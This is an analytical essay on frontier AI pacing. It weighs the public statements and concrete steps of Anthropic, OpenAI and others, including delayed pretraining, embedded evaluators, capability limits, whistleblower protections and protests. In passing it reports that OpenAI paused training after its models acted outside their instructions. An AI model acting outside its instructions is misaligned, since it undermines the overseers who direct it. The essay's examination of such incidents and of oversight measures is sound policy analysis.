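| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No "we" | Nobody named | Treat extinction as a priority | Not mentioned | Not addressed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | The signers | Nobody named, but presumably governments | Prohibit it until there is consensus and public support | Not mentioned | No |
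| MIRI, 2025 | Humanity | Governments, led by the US and China | Halt development by treaty | Yudkowsky once set out to build it | No |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Humanity | Companies, and governments to some extent | Take precautions and pass limited rules | Helped to document scaling laws | The "rite of passage" is |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The signers | The US government | Support work on tools for pacing | Employers described in the third person | Not addressed |
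| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies that build AI, sometimes everyone | Companies first, then governments | Admit evaluators, agree on limits and slow down | Incidents at Anthropic too | He argues for going slower, not for stopping |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic, sometimes democracies | Congress and regulators | Require tests and waits, and block unsafe training | Anthropic's lead speeds up the field | A halt is "infeasible" |
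| Wang, November 2026 | Humanity and the industry | The whole industry | Leave the "default path" | No promise that Meta will slow down, Fithian says | "Arriving", but people should question the assumption |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI, sometimes everyone | Frontier companies | Agree on limits and prove safeguards before passing them | Paused some work in September | No, OpenAI would rather never build it than lose control |

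### What the demands mean for one engineer

An engineer at a frontier company is about to start making a model better at AI research. If the prohibition became law and covered her project, she would have to refuse. The Statement doesn't say what she should do before then. People can support a law without already living by it, as someone who wants higher taxes needn't send the government extra money. But the reason for this law is that the work could kill people. If she believes that, she has a reason to refuse now, unless she thinks refusing would achieve nothing.

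The July letter allows her to carry on while the government pays for research and opens negotiations. It sets no deadline, which leaves unclear how long she should carry on if the government does nothing. Under Amodei's proposals, she could begin after the waiting period if regulators had raised no objection. Her company would owe it to the public to wait and to use the time well, and she would owe the evaluators honest answers.

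The demands also differ in what happens if the evidence stays unclear. Development would never resume under the prohibition, because those who want to build superintelligence must first convince scientists and the public. A waiting period alone would let it continue more slowly. Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's limits fall in between, since they would require a company to show that its safeguards had kept up before going further. How strict this requirement is depends on who judges the safeguards.

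Someone can support more than one of these demands. A treaty like MIRI's would need reliable ways to track chips and check training runs, so a person who wants a complete halt has a good reason to support the July request as well. But an employee who wants the option to slow down may not want a complete halt, and may believe that companies should slow down for a few months and then build superintelligence.

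### "Humanity" and "inevitable"

Critics say that this vocabulary hides the choices of a few companies. Replying to Amodei's January essay, Tax Research UK insists that the outcome is "politically chosen" rather than determined by technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, in its version on the AI Snake Oil blog, also rejects technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself decides its future. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

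"Humanity" describes those who would suffer from a catastrophe, since everyone might, but usually not those who are causing the danger. One check is to replace the word with names. Wang's claim then becomes that what Meta, its competitors and a few governments do over the next year will have great consequences. This is at least as true as the original, and it prompts readers to ask what Meta will do.

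"Inevitable" can mean that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one company does, or that somebody will build it whatever everyone does. The companies have some evidence for the first claim, because several of them are trying. The second requires much more evidence, because it implies that even a binding agreement among the leading states would fail. Falling chip prices and the difficulty of finding secret projects are reasons to expect such an agreement to fail eventually, but it could still delay superintelligence by ten or twenty years.

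If nobody can prevent superintelligence, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and companies' only duty to the public is to build it carefully. A company that claims superintelligence is inevitable is therefore relieving itself of a duty, so it should have to give evidence for the claim. In January Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can be self-fulfilling in the same way, if each company builds it because it expects the others to.

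Some critics go too far in the other direction. Tax Research UK itself says that AI will become powerful, and leaves open only which institutions will deal with it. And even if people chose to start a race, it doesn't follow that any one of them can end it.

### Rules that suit the companies that ask for them

On 1 December Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduced a joke that Amodei's first essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that regulating only frontier companies lets them write the rules and "close the club behind them". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his objection that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

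The circumstances make the suspicion reasonable. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In September, Amodei had recommended coordinated pacing partly because it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills to tighten export controls, but this is weak evidence that either company would accept a sacrifice, because the bills would hold back Chinese competitors and impose most of their costs on companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment.

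Other parts of Amodei's proposals are harder to explain as self-interest. He wants any federal law to be a floor, so that states can pass stricter ones, whereas a company that wanted light regulation would prefer a single weak law. He would keep companies liable for carelessness even when they comply with the law. He would also exempt smaller developers, and Lawfare reports that he cites laws in California and New York with provisions that apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this protects them. The exemption helps a company that never approaches the frontier, but not a newcomer about to challenge the leaders. The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge of self-interest altogether and thinks Amodei feels a genuine obligation to describe what he sees coming.

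Nobody can settle the dispute by guessing at Amodei's motives. Readers have more reason to worry about a company's financial interest when they cannot check its evidence themselves, and they cannot do so when a frontier company's case depends on unreleased models. The same caution applies to opponents of regulation, including Le Pogam, who also has a business to protect.

The Hot Air column alleges that Anthropic's associates control the organisations likely to audit AI companies. Even if that is false, an auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be lenient with it. Legislators could deal with this by having a public agency choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies.

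They could also look at how a rule would affect the company that proposes it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, each needs six months to build a new model once it can use its last one for research, and the law imposes a wait of 75 days, or about two and a half months. If each company has to wait after every large improvement on its own previous model, both take eight and a half months, and the leader stays three months ahead. If a company has to wait only when its model is more capable than any competitor's, the leader takes eight and a half months and its competitor takes six, so the lead shrinks to half a month. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the second rule. In Diario TI's summary, the legal wait would cover a "much more capable" model, and Congress would have to decide whether that means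 more capable than the company's own last model or than everyone's.

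## What companies, employees and citizens have done

The public appeals mostly call for rules that don't exist yet. Meanwhile, companies decide how fast to develop AI, employees decide what to accept, and citizens protest and vote. What they do is often better evidence of which duties they accept than anything they publish, though some actions are much better evidence than others.

An observer learns most about how careful a company is from steps that require sacrifice, because careful companies are much more likely than careless ones to take them. Suppose she thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and it makes a pledge that 95 per cent of careful companies and 90 per cent of careless ones would make. Her estimate that it is careful should rise only from 50 to 51 per cent. If the company instead makes a sacrifice that 80 per cent of careful companies and 20 per cent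 of careless ones would make, her estimate should rise to 80 per cent.

This works only if she can tell that the company really waited, because a careless company can falsely claim that it did. She also needs to know whether the company would keep waiting if its rivals did nothing, and whether it will continue after people stop paying attention.

### Promises that Anthropic changed

One possible duty of a frontier company is to write down in advance the conditions for starting a training run. Anthropic did something similar in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The company grouped the safeguards into numbered levels and promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3.

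In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's policy at the time gave general capability thresholds for level 4 but left out the detailed warning signs the company had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company's list of major changes omitted the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page showed it.

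In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The old pledge applied regardless of what other companies did and could have been extremely expensive to keep. It lasted 29 months. Anthropic can argue that a company without a lead would achieve little by pausing alone, which is how a company in an assurance game would reason. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, and a competitor that has seen it withdraw one promise has less reason to rely on the next. Anthropic still postponed a training run within a year of the change.

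### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused or delayed training several times in late summer and autumn 2026, after its models had acted outside their instructions. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its latest models again. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

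At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model's safety.

In July, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company was willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI then did stop some of its work unilaterally, though temporarily and only after something had gone wrong. These pauses are good evidence that a leading company is able to stop. They are weaker evidence of care than if they had come before the incident, because a company that expects lawsuits and investigations has a selfish reason to pause.

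Outsiders can check the shelved release more easily than the training pauses, because they can see that a model isn't on sale but not whether a training job is running. They also can't tell whether the safeguards OpenAI was waiting for were any good.

### What Anthropic delayed

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed "the pretraining of our next model", according to the passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Some reports said instead that the company had delayed a release. The Business Times opened its article this way, although it described the step correctly further down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, that pause will last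 until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

A company that holds back a finished model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that holding it back probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic delays pretraining instead, the next model doesn't exist yet, so neither criminals nor Anthropic's researchers can use it.

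Much of Anthropic's other work continued. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research went on and will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. If it made up for a third of the six weeks, the real delay would be four weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, a possibility that nobody outside the company can rule out.

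Competitors didn't wait either. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. These releases increase what Anthropic loses by delaying. They don't show that Google was careless, since it may have tested each model well.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. It also points to the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. There the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership after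 it.

The prospectus is nonetheless the best public evidence that the delay is real. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. The filing also shows that the company had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it.

The cost of the delay to Anthropic is harder to establish. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. The Business Times also reports that the shares had fallen the week before. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could easily afford to wait six weeks, but it also had new shareholders who might object to a longer wait. It is a public benefit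 corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose, so its directors can't claim that the law forbids them to put safety first.

Anthropic has given some detail about how it is using the time. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

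These changes may outlast the delay. A company can restart a training run in a day, but bringing back researchers who have begun other projects takes longer, and the clusters will still be there in January. But outsiders can't tell how far the balance has shifted without knowing how many people still work on capabilities.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The company could answer this by publishing its conditions now and letting someone else confirm that it has met them.

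### Why it doesn't stop altogether

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed in September that Amodei had committed Anthropic to being watched, but that every measure that would slow it down depended on other people. The November delay partly answers this criticism, because Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals, though it still hasn't offered to stop alone.

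A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends this position with an example. In the example, superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would therefore lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The example leaves out the possibility that other companies would follow. Suppose that if Anthropic stopped, there would be a probability q that everyone slowed down, and that this would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. Stopping is better when 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) is greater than 0.8, which requires q to be above about 57 per cent. Few people would put it that high without some sign from the other companies. But OpenAI's staff could make the same calculation with the names reversed, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't both be the safer company.

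### Fourteen days

During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, staff can use a new frontier model for alignment, security and safety work but not for capabilities research. The boundary isn't always clear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work but also make the model a better research assistant. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge such cases but doesn't say that anyone will check whether staff observe the waiting period or publish a record of how they used the model.

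The rule probably slows research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 10 per cent faster, waiting 14 days loses 1.4 days' worth of work at the old pace. If it doubles the speed of research, the same wait loses 14 days' worth. The rule therefore slows research most when recursive self-improvement is fastest, as Amodei wants.

The rule's main value now may be that staff practise studying a model before they rely on it. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, so it may not be permanent. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The blogger uses this against him, but Amodei offers the 14 days as a first step towards a legal requirement, which is consistent with that view.

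### Letting outsiders in

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for the others. According to Infobae, he offered the evaluators desks, badges, company computers, and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

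Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman replied that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same". This is a good example of what Amodei calls the Race to the Top, since one company made a promise and its main competitor quickly matched it. The promise was also easy to match, because neither company had to build anything more slowly.

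By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei. The blogger thezvi thinks the companies are doing some good by letting evaluators in, but that they haven't shared everything an employee can see because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's earlier study of Anthropic illustrates this problem, since the company removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

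Embedded evaluators could still make the other promises easier to check. With a badge and a company computer, they could confirm when the next training run begins and see which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. This could reassure the public only if the evaluators were free to say that a company had broken a promise and the company could not dismiss them for it.

### Agreements between companies

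On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the Accord sets out four layers of oversight but relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

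Most of the leading American developers and their main supplier of chips signed the Accord, which can help if each company is holding back only because it doubts the others. But a company that breaks the Accord pays no fine. If racing alone is worth more to a company than a joint pause, the Accord doesn't change that. Google made no promise to slow down by signing, so it could go on releasing models without breaking its word.

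On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports his warning that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in safety.

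The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki published OpenAI's results as a first step, although he admitted that this helps competitors. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the results as logarithms, with lower numbers for better models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, each corresponds to the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next word or fragment.

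| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

A limit would have to be above 0.70 to take effect before those further abilities appear. The model at 0.76 is less than 0.06 from any such limit, a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Companies may not have long to negotiate if they want to set the limit in time.

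Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A company could also stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system, since a model that reasons step by step can do more without predicting text any better. The proposal is still a serious start on the candidate duty to help set up a coordinated pause, because OpenAI disclosed information that its rivals can use in order to make it.

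| Step | Cost to whoever took it | Can outsiders check it? | Depends on rivals? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Possibly very high | In part | Not originally | Removed after 29 months |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of training | Barely | No | Two weeks in August; no fixed end in September |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a planned product | Yes | No | OpenAI can reverse it |
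| Embedded evaluators | Some risk to trade secrets | Yes, within the access given | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic | As long as the company lets them stay |
| White House Accord | Little so far | In part | Joint | No legal force |
| Pachocki's limits | Information useful to rivals | Not without OpenAI's data | Yes | Not yet in force |
| Delayed pretraining | Up to six weeks or more | Mainly through the prospectus | No | Until January at the earliest |
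| 14-day wait | Small at present | No | No | An experiment |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | More than 100 people's capabilities work | Not from published figures | No | Slow to reverse |

### What Anthropic asked for in private

A frontier company may also have a duty to let a body with democratic authority set the limit of acceptable risk, and its lobbying shows how far it accepts that duty. In October, Politico reported on the draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft required a court order to halt a model and allowed a halt only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

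Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should be a floor that states may exceed. Anthropic may have changed its mind. Two days after Politico's report, one of its policy staff had promised to revise the part about state laws. It is unclear whether the company would have revised the draft if nobody had leaked it.

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging from years of covering companies that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Sacks and Albergotti can both be partly right, because sincere people can still prefer lenient rules for themselves. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whose argument UA.News summarises, says that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, which would make the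 unpublished draft more suspect than the essay.

### Employees who spoke or left

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff criticise them openly, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public when everything else has failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

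The letter followed a dispute at OpenAI about agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused such an agreement and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements and let them keep their shares. This is one of the clearest cases in which speaking out changed what a frontier company did.

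Signing the July 2026 letter on pacing was much safer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi counted 1,224 signers and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the list, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may value their privacy, but others may fear that their employer's goodwill won't last.

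Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September was more costly. Prothom Alo reported his warning that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, and Anthropic went public about two months later, so he probably gave up a great deal of money. His resignation didn't depend on anyone else resigning, and he can't easily undo it.

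The effects of Coxon's resignation are uncertain. Infobae points out that Amodei's first pacing essay, published within days, repeats Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. But Amodei gave other reasons for writing it and may have started before Coxon left, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon caused it. The resignation attracted attention, and Palisade interviewed other insiders afterwards. But Anthropic could replace Coxon, and there is no public evidence that his leaving slowed its research.

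Internal objections may have achieved more at OpenAI. If KTVU is right that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns, those researchers met the candidate duties by reporting a danger to people who could act on it. Such successes are easy to miss because private conversations between employees and managers rarely make the news.

In late November, employees took their concerns to Axios, and at least two members of Congress responded publicly. Speaking to Axios can't have caused Anthropic's delay, because the company's prospectus had disclosed the decision to delay a month earlier, though some of the employees may have argued for it inside the company before that. Most of what they reported is hard for outsiders to check because it concerns models that nobody else has seen.

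### What the law protects

In a March 2025 draft report, experts appointed by California's governor recommended protection for whistleblowers. According to Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*, State Senator Scott Wiener said he was considering which of the experts' recommendations to include in his bill, SB 53. California adopted the bill that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

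SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it on what the company is doing in response.

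The law addresses much of the 2024 letter, since employees no longer have to show that their company broke another law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who prepares training data and happens to see a failed test. It also doesn't list journalists among the people employees can safely report to, so it wouldn't have protected someone merely for talking to Axios.

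Protection for whistleblowers depends on where they work. In the European Union, rules that protect people who report breaches of EU law have covered the AI Act since August 2026. They are less useful to someone worried about a danger the Act doesn't prohibit. A frontier company could close many of these gaps now by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who reports an honest safety concern to a regulator.

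### Protests and hearings

Citizens have little access to the companies, but some have protested outside their offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks to demand that the company stop its work, which it did not do. His protest was hard on him and easy to verify, which shows that he was sincere, but it gave him no power over the board.

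Larger groups followed. More than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic in San Francisco, according to Tech Trenches, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic isn't a safe company. Common Dreams reports on a March Against AI Extinction in London in November 2026. Anthropic had told investors about its delay weeks before the march, so the march can't have caused the delay. Protests might still make later restraint more likely by worrying recruits or showing politicians that voters care.

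Hearings put statements on the public record, but they don't always lead to laws. Amodei told a Senate committee in July 2023 that AI could soon help people make biological weapons, and he asked for mandatory testing. More than three years later, he was still asking Congress for it. In October 2026, New York's city council heard from company staff and people who had recently left, KSAT reported. The city has little power over a training run in California, but the testimony gave voters questions to ask their representatives.

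Campaigners helped defeat an attempt by some members of Congress in 2025 to impose a years-long ban on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that the proposal's supporters couldn't find even 50 votes in the Senate, which removed it by 99 votes to 1. If it had passed, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53. Governors and state attorneys general also objected, and nobody has measured how much each group contributed.

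### The November elections

Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterm elections. The Business Times reports that these victories and growing public concern about AI have made Congress more likely to pass a safety law. Senator Bernie Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari argued that the country couldn't wait until 2027.

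The result changes who controls the agenda in Congress, but it doesn't show that people voted because of AI, since they also care about prices, health care and the president. To find out whether AI affected their votes, researchers would need to compare similar districts whose candidates took different positions on it, or ask voters before the election which issues mattered most to them.

Before the elections, technology companies and investors set up political funds to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Transformer argued in 2025 that people exaggerated the threat from these funds, because there was only weak evidence that the cryptocurrency industry's similar fund had swung elections. A fund can still influence politicians who fear it might be used against them.

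Voting takes a citizen very little effort, and its effects last at least until the next election. Those effects also depend on President Trump, who has been sceptical of slowing down. If he vetoes a bill, two thirds of both houses must vote to override him, so a law that limits training runs in 2027 would need either his signature or many Republican votes.
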